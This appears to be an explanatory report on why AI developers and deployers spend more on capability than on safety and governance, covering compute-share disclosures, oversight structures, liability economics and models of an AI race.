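# Why organisations fund AI capability ahead of governance, and what has been tried to correct it

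## What counts as capability spending and what counts as governance

Capability spending is the money, staff time and computing power that organisations building or using artificial intelligence (AI) put into making AI systems more able and putting them to use. Governance spending goes towards finding out what harm the systems may do, limiting it, and answering for it when it happens. The two compete for the same resources, most visibly in companies that train their own models.

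Suppose an AI company has 100,000 chips for the coming quarter and cannot get more. Half are used to answer customers' queries, and the other half are used for research, mostly on the next model. The safety team asks for 2,000 chips for six weeks to test whether that model would help an amateur break into computer networks. No chips are idle, so granting the request would either delay the next model a little or slow service for some customers.

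*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of where extra compute for safety research should come from during a period of very fast AI progress. If it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety work more time but also delays better services for customers. Taking compute from customers alone involves the smaller loss if they stand to gain more than a certain amount once the fast period ends. Below that amount, the loss is smaller if some compute also comes from capability research. In the baseline version, early safety work using compute taken from customers lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent on a milder starting assumption. These results are not forecasts, because Gan chose the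 starting probabilities.

Compute is scarce even at Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI models run on. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research division there, can be told "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold" when he asks for more. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the most intense conversations inside the company are about who gets compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he gave the shortage as one reason for cancelling Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI also reassessed its compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024), so a team's allocation was not permanent.

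### Where the line runs

Capability spending goes towards making AI systems more capable or putting them to use. Governance spending goes towards finding, limiting and taking responsibility for the harm those systems may do. It includes safety research, testing, compliance and audit. Both kinds of spending include money, staff and compute (the computing power of AI chips, usually measured in chip-hours).

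A common way to express the balance at an AI company is the safety share, the fraction of its research compute that goes to safety work. In the example above, the test takes almost 2 per cent of the company's research compute for the quarter, but just under 1 per cent of all its chip-hours. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing two companies has to know which one each company published.

The numerator is harder to count because much work serves both purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, as aiming to make the model helpful and harmless in the same process. An accountant could book it under either heading. When Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" for OpenAI's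 Astra model, he could have meant anything from tests that might have stopped the release to training that made the product more pleasant to use. Filters that screen customers' queries for misuse are plainly governance, but they use compute each time a customer types something, so a safety share based on research compute leaves them out.

Anyone who wants to slow AI development by capping the compute used for capabilities has to define what counts as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Cutting the activities it covers should really slow progress, it should hold up when companies relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would pass all three, but would give the company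 no reason to move compute into safety. Their narrower definition deliberately errs towards counting harmless work as capabilities rather than missing capabilities work. They also exclude activities that use little compute. That makes sense for a compute cap, but it would be a poor rule for measuring governance as a whole, because compliance lawyers and auditors use almost no compute.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to keep accounts under such a definition. Each company would log every workload in chip-hours, along with details such as who ran it and on which model, then sort the entries into capabilities and everything else and publish the totals. They concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but argue that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size matters little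 for the capability total but could be larger than the whole safety share if that share is small. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies report how they allocate compute. This report covers the shares themselves later, with the other measurements of the gap.

### Developers and deployers

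Everything so far concerns developers, the few companies that train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Deployers are a far larger group, made up of hospitals, banks, retailers and public offices that buy access to a model and build it into their work. The two groups are in different positions, but people often discuss "AI governance budgets" without distinguishing between them.

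A deployer spends on capability when it buys licences, connects the model to its own records and teaches staff to use it. It spends on governance when it vets the supplier, checks the system's output, keeps records for regulators and deals with complaints. It rarely owns chips, so its scarce resources are money and qualified people. It also cannot repair the model. If a bank finds that a system it bought treats some loan applicants unfairly, it can restrict the system, add human checks or stop using it, but retraining is up to the supplier. A developer can change the model, but often knows little about the loan office that uses it.

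Developers and deployers can therefore both miss a harm. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users, that little information passes between these groups, and that a fault in one widely used model can surface in every application built on it. A deployer with a large governance budget can still miss a flaw that only the developer could have found. A survey of companies that buy AI therefore doesn't measure what a frontier developer spends on safety, and a developer's safety share can't be used to infer what hospitals spend on governance. Firms such as Microsoft and Google both develop and deploy AI, so they need a separate set of figures for each role.

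### The oversight function and its paymaster

An oversight function is a unit whose job is to check other units in an organisation and, if necessary, stop them. Risk, compliance, safety and audit departments are the usual examples. These units are at a disadvantage in budget meetings because, unlike sales, they earn no revenue, and nobody can prove that the accidents they may have prevented would have happened. If a firm cuts its oversight unit by a third and has no accidents the next year, the cut looks like a good decision, though the firm may only have been lucky. The unit's visible results are delays and refusals, which annoy the people whose projects it holds up. Those people, or their superiors, often set the unit's budget.

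Banks and organisations in many other industries usually divide responsibility for managing risk into three lines. Most follow the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is the business itself, meaning the people who provide the product or service and manage its risks. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing what they should. The board, or equivalent highest governing body, sits above all three, and outside auditors provide a further check.

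In a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, the lending department would be the first line, responsible for the system's decisions. The compliance department would set how often someone must test those decisions for discrimination, and would object if the results were bad. Internal audit would later check whether the tests took place and whether anyone acted on them, and would report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out a similar scheme for AI companies. There the first line runs from research leads and product managers up to the executives in charge of research or product development, while a chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

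The three lines get their money in different ways. Under the IIA's model, the board approves and resources the audit plan for the third line, and it hires and fires the head of internal audit. The second line, which includes compliance departments and safety teams that review other people's models, has no such protection. It is part of management, and according to the IIA's position paper, second line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and some financial regulators require it, but the department still works inside the organisation that it monitors. Nvidia's own rules for its AI models, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them, send the detailed risk assessment to an independent committee only at the highest of five risk levels. At the second-highest, a business unit leader has to approve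 it, which leaves the decision in the first line.

The IIA replaced its position paper on the Three Lines Model in July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the new *Statement of Position* is written mainly for boards and keeps the model's core structure.

The arrangement is popular, but it is unclear how well it works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75 per cent of the internal auditors who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and in 2022 he saw no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it. Critics he reviews point out that firms have tended to reward the first line for profit over caution, that second-line staff work so closely with the profit-makers that they pick up their attitudes, and that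 when several units are in charge, each can assume another is watching. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it, a criticism that applies especially to AI because the first line understands the technology best.

One attempt to get around that is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor whose access inside an AI company is close to an employee's. Anthropic has announced plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations on these terms.

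### Four terms from economics

Internal politics explains part of the imbalance between capability and governance spending. The rest comes from economic incentives, which depend on who bears the harm from failures and who benefits from successful research.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning keeps its neighbours awake, but their lost sleep doesn't appear in the bar's accounts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, where the cost of developing the product doesn't include the harm to the victims.

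A spillover is a benefit that a firm's rivals get from its research without paying. If a restaurant spends months finding a better way to keep fish fresh and its cook then moves to the restaurant next door, the neighbour gets the method free. Similarly, when a technique for catching dangerous behaviour in AI models is published, rival firms can use it without paying, whoever funded the research.

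Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else, such as an insurer, bears the loss. A cyclist with full theft cover may stop using a heavy lock.

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. An uninsured driver without savings cannot pay for the damage if he crashes into a house, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives him little reason to drive carefully. Even a very large company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster.

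### Three ways to move the budget

If the ordinary budget process underfunds an oversight function, some other mechanism has to counteract that. The three main kinds differ in who applies the pressure.

An internal mandate comes from an organisation's own board or chief executive, who may promise a fixed safety share or adopt a safety framework (an AI company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the company will stop). This is the quickest mechanism to set up but also the easiest to undo, because the people who made the promise can usually change it.

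Regulation comes from a public authority, which can order a firm to ring-fence spending, meaning to set aside money that it may use only for a named purpose such as compliance. The authority can also impose a growth limit, which bars the firm from expanding its assets or output until it has repaired its oversight function. Or it can charge the industry fees to pay for its own inspectors. This oversight doesn't depend on the firm's budget, though the regulator may come to depend on the industry's money.

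Insurance regulates behaviour through the insurer, which would have to pay for the damage. The insurer can inspect customers, refuse cover, or charge more until they take precautions. But cover also creates moral hazard, because customers who have it may take less care. The net regulatory effect is the harm prevented by the insurer's checks and conditions minus the harm caused by that reduced care.

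Cases as different as a bank under a growth limit and an AI company with a compute pledge can be compared by asking who set the oversight function's budget before the change, what caused the change, and what it achieved in numbers. If the same people still control the budget, the mechanism has changed less than it seems. The cause matters because a scandal, a statute and a founder's conviction may all produce the same increase, but the increases do not last equally long. Figures for what the change achieved must separate inputs from results, since a firm can double its compliance staff without preventing a single accident. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on the real-world effect of AI risk management is still limited.

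The last question is how people evaded the mechanism or eroded it. A company can evade it by booking ordinary product work as safety research. Erosion is slower and can happen without bad intent. If the sum set aside for oversight stays fixed while the rest of the company doubles in size, the same money oversees a smaller share of the company's work.

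## How big the gap is: compute figures, budgets and surveys

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. This is the best single figure on the gap so far because it comes from a company that trains frontier models, covers a stated period, and compares safety work with total research and development in the same unit.

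Anthropic published the estimate alongside figures on how much of its research AI systems now do, and on how it monitors its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the post came days after Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are expensive, draw a lot of power and leave logs, so compute is easier to verify than the number of safety researchers, a title a company can give to almost any employee. Anthropic also had a policy to promote, since one use it discussed for such tracking, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, is reserving part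 of a developer's compute for safety.

### What the 6 per cent includes

The denominator is research and development compute, which excludes the chips used to answer customers' queries. If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety work used 3 per cent of the total.

The numerator is narrow too. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, explains that Anthropic left out work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Both exclusions lower the figure, so Anthropic calls it conservative. But Anthropic itself decided which projects were safety research, and it describes the measurements as a prototype. Comparisons between laboratories would still need a common method and independent checks.

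Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly reflect the total effort. For example, the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. Their reading uses hardly any compute, however important it is. But a team may also use little compute because it can't get more. Researchers who expect a refusal will design small experiments, which makes it look as if safety research needs little compute. The 6 per cent fits either explanation, and telling them apart would require knowing how much compute the safety teams asked for and how much of it the company refused.

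A week is also a short time to judge by, because research compute jumps when a large training run starts and drops when it ends. For example, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested and hardened its research systems, and that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. If the chips had gone to customers instead, OpenAI's safety share would have risen even though safety work got no more chips. Anthropic's July snapshot can't show whether that week was typical, or whether the share was rising or falling.

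A percentage also doesn't show how much money is involved. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week in question. If all of that had gone to research, 6 per cent would have been about $600 million. The real amount was lower because some of the spending went on serving customers.

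Even so, Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. In 2026 it is spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If research takes at least about 18 per cent of that, 6 per cent of research compute costs more than the 2023 total. Anthropic's safety researchers therefore probably have a larger compute budget than the entire company had three years earlier. But the company's total compute spending has also risen, by about fourfold a year according to You's figures, against threefold at OpenAI. With fourfold growth, if a safety team's budget doubled every year, its share of the total would still halve every year.

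### What other laboratories have published

No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable share. Constantin reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of that work. This figure can't be converted into a share of all research compute without knowing how much of the research the system covers. If it covers a tenth, monitoring adds only about 2 per cent to the total compute cost of research.

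This 20 per cent covers running one OpenAI safeguard and is unrelated to the 20 per cent of compute that OpenAI once pledged to safety research. Anthropic's figure covers safety research and leaves out the classifiers it runs as safeguards, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure, focuses on how coding agents have changed the work of OpenAI's researchers. The researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. These are useful measurements of the speed of capability research, but they don't show how much governance goes with it.

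Outsiders have had some success in estimating the denominator, which is spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on it in 2024. The other two companies they compared, the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over twelve months and Z.ai $216 million. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not the cost of its own hardware.

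Denain and Wu do not separate safety from other research, so their figures don't show safety's share. They note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and that stock market listings have been their best source. They hoped that listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more information. A prospectus includes a company's spending, but the safety share will remain unknown unless the company also breaks that spending down by purpose.

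### Why the ratios disagree

In public debate, estimates of the ratio of capability spending to safety spending range from about 100 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. None of them appears to come from a primary source, such as a company's accounts or its own breakdown of spending. They differ so widely mainly because people calculate them from different quantities.

Suppose a laboratory employs 3,000 people, of whom 150 work on safety. Its research compute costs $4 billion a year, and safety projects use $80 million of that. In the same year it spends $40 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods. It now has three ratios:

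| What the ratio compares | Capability side | Safety side | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 2,850 people | 150 people | 19 to 1 |
| Research compute | $3.92 billion | $80 million | 49 to 1 |
| Total capital spending and safety compute | $40 billion | $80 million | 500 to 1 |

The staff and compute ratios are both fair descriptions of this laboratory. They differ because a safety employee there uses only about 40 per cent as much compute as the average colleague. The staff ratio exaggerates the gap a little because it counts everyone outside the safety team as working on capability, including lawyers and canteen staff.

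The ratio of 500 to 1 is much harder to defend. A data centre lasts for years and serves customers as well as researchers, while the $80 million pays for a single year of safety research. Some of that research may also run in the new data centres, in which case part of its cost is counted as capability spending. Replacing the $80 million with, say, $4 million that the laboratory gives to outside safety researchers would raise the ratio to 10,000 to 1, even though the laboratory itself had not changed.

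Dividing the whole industry's capital spending by the safety budgets of a few developers creates a further mismatch, because the spending covers many data centres that those developers don't use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. The other users may have their own governance budgets, which the ratio leaves out.

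The gap can just as easily look too small, because people often take the cost of a model to be the cost of its final training run, the one that produces the released version. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research in 2024. The rest went on experiments, generating data and other research. A safety budget of $50 million would have been a tenth of the cost of the final runs but only a hundredth of the total. The final runs' share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, so the size of the distortion varies between companies.

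A project's share of spending can also differ from its share of computation. During experiments, chips tend to sit idle between jobs, and some jobs fail, whereas engineers keep the hardware busy during a final training run. The same amount of money therefore buys less computation in research. If safety projects consist mostly of small experiments, their share of computation could be lower than their share of spending.

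A useful ratio covers the same organisation and period, and uses the same unit, on both sides. Anthropic's estimate does this and comes to about 16 to 1, far below the other ratios in circulation. It doesn't show that the industry as a whole is close to 16 to 1, because a developer willing to publish its safety share probably has a larger share than one that isn't.

### Work that belongs on both sides

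Even when capability and safety spending are measured in the same units, someone has to decide how to classify work that serves both, such as training a model to follow instructions. A customer who asks an agent to tidy a folder without deleting anything wants it to obey because losing files is a nuisance. A safety researcher also wants it to obey, but because a powerful system that ignores its instructions could do far more harm.

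Suppose a laboratory spends 6 per cent of its research compute on work that is clearly safety research, 20 per cent on training models to follow instructions, and 74 per cent on work that is clearly capability research. If it counts the instruction training as capability research, its safety share is 6 per cent and the ratio of capability to safety is about 16 to 1. Reclassifying that training as safety research would more than quadruple the safety share, to 26 per cent, and reduce the ratio to below 3 to 1.

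That possibility was the main worry behind the definition of "capabilities activities" that Westover and Sheffield proposed in November 2026. Their definition, meant for a limit on capability compute, exempts only fairly narrow kinds of safety work and product development. They suggest dropping one or both exemptions if disputes over them become too hard to settle. Under this approach, the instruction training in the example would most likely count as capability.

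Westover and Sheffield prefer to overcount capability research because undercounting it does more damage. When an auditor counts a harmless safety project as capability, the company loses only a little room under the limit. But if capability research can pass as safety, the company can move more and more of its research under that heading, and AI progress continues at nearly the old speed while the published figures show a slowdown. They accept that their method will misclassify many individual projects, and they don't offer the total as a test of whether a particular activity really makes models more capable.

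They didn't count everything an AI company does, partly to leave room for safety work and partly because a limit that also covered serving customers might encourage a company to keep its best models to itself. When people outside the company can use its models, power is less concentrated and the public learns more about what the models can do.

Dean and Larsen, whose accounting scheme appeared on the same day, lean the same way. For them, capability compute is compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work improves safety too. They also count the compute spent on customers' queries if the company later trains on the results. To show what a disclosure might look like, they made up a breakdown of one company's compute:

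| Use of compute | Share of the total |
| --- | --- |
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Customers' queries that feed into training | 2% |

In this invented company, research that doesn't advance capabilities takes 4 per cent of all compute, or almost 6 per cent of research compute. Including the classifiers raises the non-capability share to 8 per cent of all compute, so the company could publicise whichever of the three figures suited it.

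Anthropic's estimate also excludes dual-purpose work from safety, which is part of why its safety share is low. Undercounting safety is the right way to err if the aim is to limit AI progress, but it makes the share a flawed measure of how seriously a company takes safety. A laboratory could abandon all its instruction training, use the chips to make its models more capable, and report the same safety share as before. Researchers might also start to avoid safety work with commercial value, because it wouldn't raise the published share.

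Separate totals for work that serves only safety, only capability, and both would be more informative than a single total. Readers could then calculate the 6 per cent and the 26 per cent for themselves, and would more easily notice a sudden shift from one category to another. A company could still misfile individual projects, but anyone who compared its reports from month to month could see it.

### Companies that buy AI

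Compute shares are of little use for measuring the gap at hospitals, banks and other deployers, which rarely own chips. The limited evidence on these organisations comes largely from surveys of executives, which mostly cover governance arrangements and attitudes rather than spending.

In a 2026 survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 51 per cent of chief executives said they had a formal approach to AI risk. This indicates how common such arrangements are, but not their size. A "formal approach" could mean a department that can stop a project, or a four-page policy that nobody uses. Suppose a bank spends $20 million on AI licences and on connecting the software to its records, and $200,000 on checking the results. It spends a hundred times as much on capability as on governance, yet its chief executive could truthfully be among the 51 per cent. The survey also covers only chief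 executives, and a head of compliance might have rated the same company's approach less favourably.

Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 US leaders in 2026. A random sample of that size would usually give percentages within about three points of the true figure. A bigger concern is that executives who have thought about AI risk may be more willing to take part. The results are also weak evidence about companies that work under other countries' laws.

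Both firms also sell advice on AI governance, so they benefit from finding that many companies are unprepared, or that those companies' competitors have already acted. This commercial interest may affect which questions the firms ask and which answers they put in the headline, even if neither invents its results. Measuring the gap among deployers would require asking each company how much it spent on AI in the past year and how much of that went on checking what the AI did.

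## Why the money goes to capability first

In a hypothetical case, an AI company is considering a $100 million safety project that would cut by one percentage point the chance that its next model causes $50 billion of damage. Society's expected gain is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is five times the project's cost. A real company could face a similar choice and turn the project down, even if its managers fully understood the risk.

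### Harm that falls on outsiders

The company weighs the cost against the share of the damage it would bear itself, through lawsuits, repairs and lost business. If that share is 10 per cent, the project saves the company an expected $50 million but costs $100 million.

| Share of the damage the company bears | Expected saving | After paying $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | $40 million | $60 million worse off |
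| 10% | $50 million | $50 million worse off |
| 20% | $100 million | Breaks even |
| 40% | $200 million | $100 million better off |

The damage that the company doesn't bear is an externality. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. Courts could make the company bear more of the damage, since victims can already sue under ordinary tort and contract law. But a victim would have to show that something the developer did caused the damage, often without knowing how the developer had managed the risk. The 10 per cent in the example could therefore stand for a one-in-five chance of having to pay half the damage.

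Uncertain liability also gives the company a cheaper way to protect itself. Suppose the disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening, which makes the expected liability $100 million. The safety project would halve both. Lawyers who halved the company's chance of losing in court would save it just as much, perhaps for $5 million, but the public would be no safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an insurer of AI risks, warns of this gap between reducing liability and reducing harm. The paper catalogues the reasons companies take too little care and identifies those that insurers could correct.

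### Too few assets to pay

If the company has assets of $4 billion, it can pay at most 8 per cent of the $50 billion, whatever a court orders, so the project is worth at most $40 million to it. Stricter liability can't change the decision unless the company has at least $10 billion to lose.

Economists have noticed a small effect in the other direction. If a disaster bankrupts a company, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims. This lowers the expected cost of precautions to the company, but the reduction is negligible when disasters are rare. If the chance of disaster after the project is 1 per cent, the reduction is about $1 million on the $100 million budget.

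Trout had earlier argued that the main problem in frontier AI was that developers had too few assets, and was surprised to reach a different conclusion. Trout tested whether each developer could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These figures are from 2025, and the larger start-ups have grown a great deal since, as Anthropic's compute spending shows.

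The conclusion also depends on the $20 billion figure, which is a limit on what insurers will cover and doesn't measure how much damage AI could do. A company with $300 billion in assets would still be judgment-proof against $1 trillion in damage. Cutting the chance of such damage by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion to society but at most $3 billion to the company.

A company may also count on government help. If the industry seems vital to the economy or national security, the state may pay for the emergency response, compensate victims or save the company from bankruptcy. Trout treats this as a growing risk in AI but notes that a rescue is less likely after a disaster that brings harsh new regulation.

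### Research and reputation that rivals share

Suppose four other companies build similar models, and the $100 million project produces a method that would also cut the risk from each of their models by one percentage point. If all five companies use the method, society gains $2.5 billion. The company that paid for the project still saves only $50 million, and the rest of the benefit is a spillover to others.

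Spillovers can discourage even a company that would profit from funding the research. If it bore 25 per cent of the damage, it would save $125 million and come out $25 million ahead. But if it expected a rival to publish the research, it could wait and save nearly $125 million without spending anything. All five companies might reason this way, and then nobody would do the research.

Trout adds that the cost of such research is mostly fixed and comes early. A company has to spend the $100 million before it knows whether the method works, and the amount is the same whether it has one million customers or a hundred million. When more companies share a market, each has fewer sales from which to recover the cost.

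Rivals can copy capability research too, so copying alone can't explain why safety research gets less money. But before rivals catch up, a company that finds a better way to train models can sell a better model for a few months, which may pay for the research, whereas a better way to prevent a rare disaster may bring in no extra sales in that time. The effect on funding should be weaker for gradual improvements to methods that companies already use in their products. Trout expects it to be strongest for exploratory work, such as designing AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

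Companies also share a reputation. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators turned against the country's whole nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Suppose the AI disaster would cost the industry $10 billion in lost business, and the company, with a fifth of the market, would lose $2 billion of that. Cutting the risk by one percentage point then saves the company another $20 million, for a total of $70 million, which is still too little to justify the project. The five companies together would save $150 million, so they would gain from paying for the project jointly, although none would pay for it alone.

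Good intentions would not fully solve this. If five well-meaning companies each have a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases such a model is almost 10 per cent. Trout therefore argues that AI companies need ways to check one another's judgement. But trust between competitors is hard to build, and antitrust law limits what they may agree to.

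### The race for the market

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues list this trade-off among the market failures in AI and add that governments face a version of it when they see AI as a strategic contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival would be worse.

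Economists have modelled races for patents since at least the 1970s. The model usually cited as the first for AI is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the effect could be. Like its companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, it covers the takeoff, a period of very fast progress that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

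Three laboratories go through the takeoff at the same time. Each chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest. More capability research gets a laboratory through the takeoff sooner, but it then reaches each dangerous stage with less safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay is also risky, because spending longer at each stage gives more time for something to go wrong.

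A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out the value of all of them. Otherwise, each keeps its ordinary business and one also wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership and makes up half of the total value. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

If all three laboratories delay by one more month, the total hazard over the takeoff falls by an amount Gan calls V. The delay also means the industry earns its money a month later, which Gan assumes costs it 0.25 per cent of those earnings' value. The prize doesn't affect the decision for the industry as a whole, because one of the laboratories wins it either way. The industry should therefore keep delaying as long as V is at least 0.25 per cent.

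A laboratory deciding alone also loses the 0.25 per cent. In addition, its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which costs it another 2.5 per cent. Its delay makes all three laboratories safer, but it counts only its own third of that benefit. It will wait only if a third of V is at least 2.75 per cent, so V has to be at least 8.25 per cent. The general condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly cost of waiting, π is the prize's share of the total value, and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent. A month of delay has to bring 33 times as much safety to persuade a racing laboratory as it does to persuade the industry acting together.

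| Scenario | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would put half their compute into capability research, and chose the value of κ to produce that split. The 69 months are a result of the model.

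In this baseline, the contest for the prize matters more than the shared hazard. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest first accounts for 63 of them, or 91 per cent. The two causes reinforce each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. If laboratories first had to count the whole hazard from their own research, removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

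That ranking reverses when Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The contest's average contribution then falls to 44 per cent, which makes the shared hazard the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the laboratories don't race at the assumed speed for any value of κ. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent, though those don't assume a takeoff at full speed. A longer takeoff affects the ranking less. If racing laboratories need 36 months, they need 84 under a common rule, and the contest still explains most of the gap.

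The model fixes safety's share of compute at 5 per cent, so it explains why laboratories hurry better than why their safety budgets are small. In the model, raising that share to 25 per cent at every laboratory lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same share would lower it to 4 per cent. Without the rule, racing laboratories already go much faster than it would allow, and they offset part of the extra safety by speeding up further. They raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, leaving nothing for customers.

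One laboratory can't do much alone either. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. Gan also expects that the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

The copying that discourages safety research would make a capability race less intense. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some findings to themselves.

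In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as summarised by Gan, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, each laboratory brings its own compute, but the baseline result is similar. Laboratories would put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research if there were two of them, 50 per cent if there were three, and everything not used for safety if there were four. If each new laboratory also adds its own danger, the others may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

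Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Agreements to go slowly are harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. Firms act on the risk they believe in, so two that underestimate it could keep racing when better-informed firms would stop.

For the company with the $100 million project, a month's delay could matter more than the budget. Suppose the prize is worth $30 billion and the project delays the release by a month. With Gan's value of κ and two evenly matched rivals, the company's chance of winning drops from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, which costs it almost $500 million in expectation. Society would gain about that much from the project, but it doesn't share the company's loss, because the rivals' combined chance of winning rises by the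 same amount.

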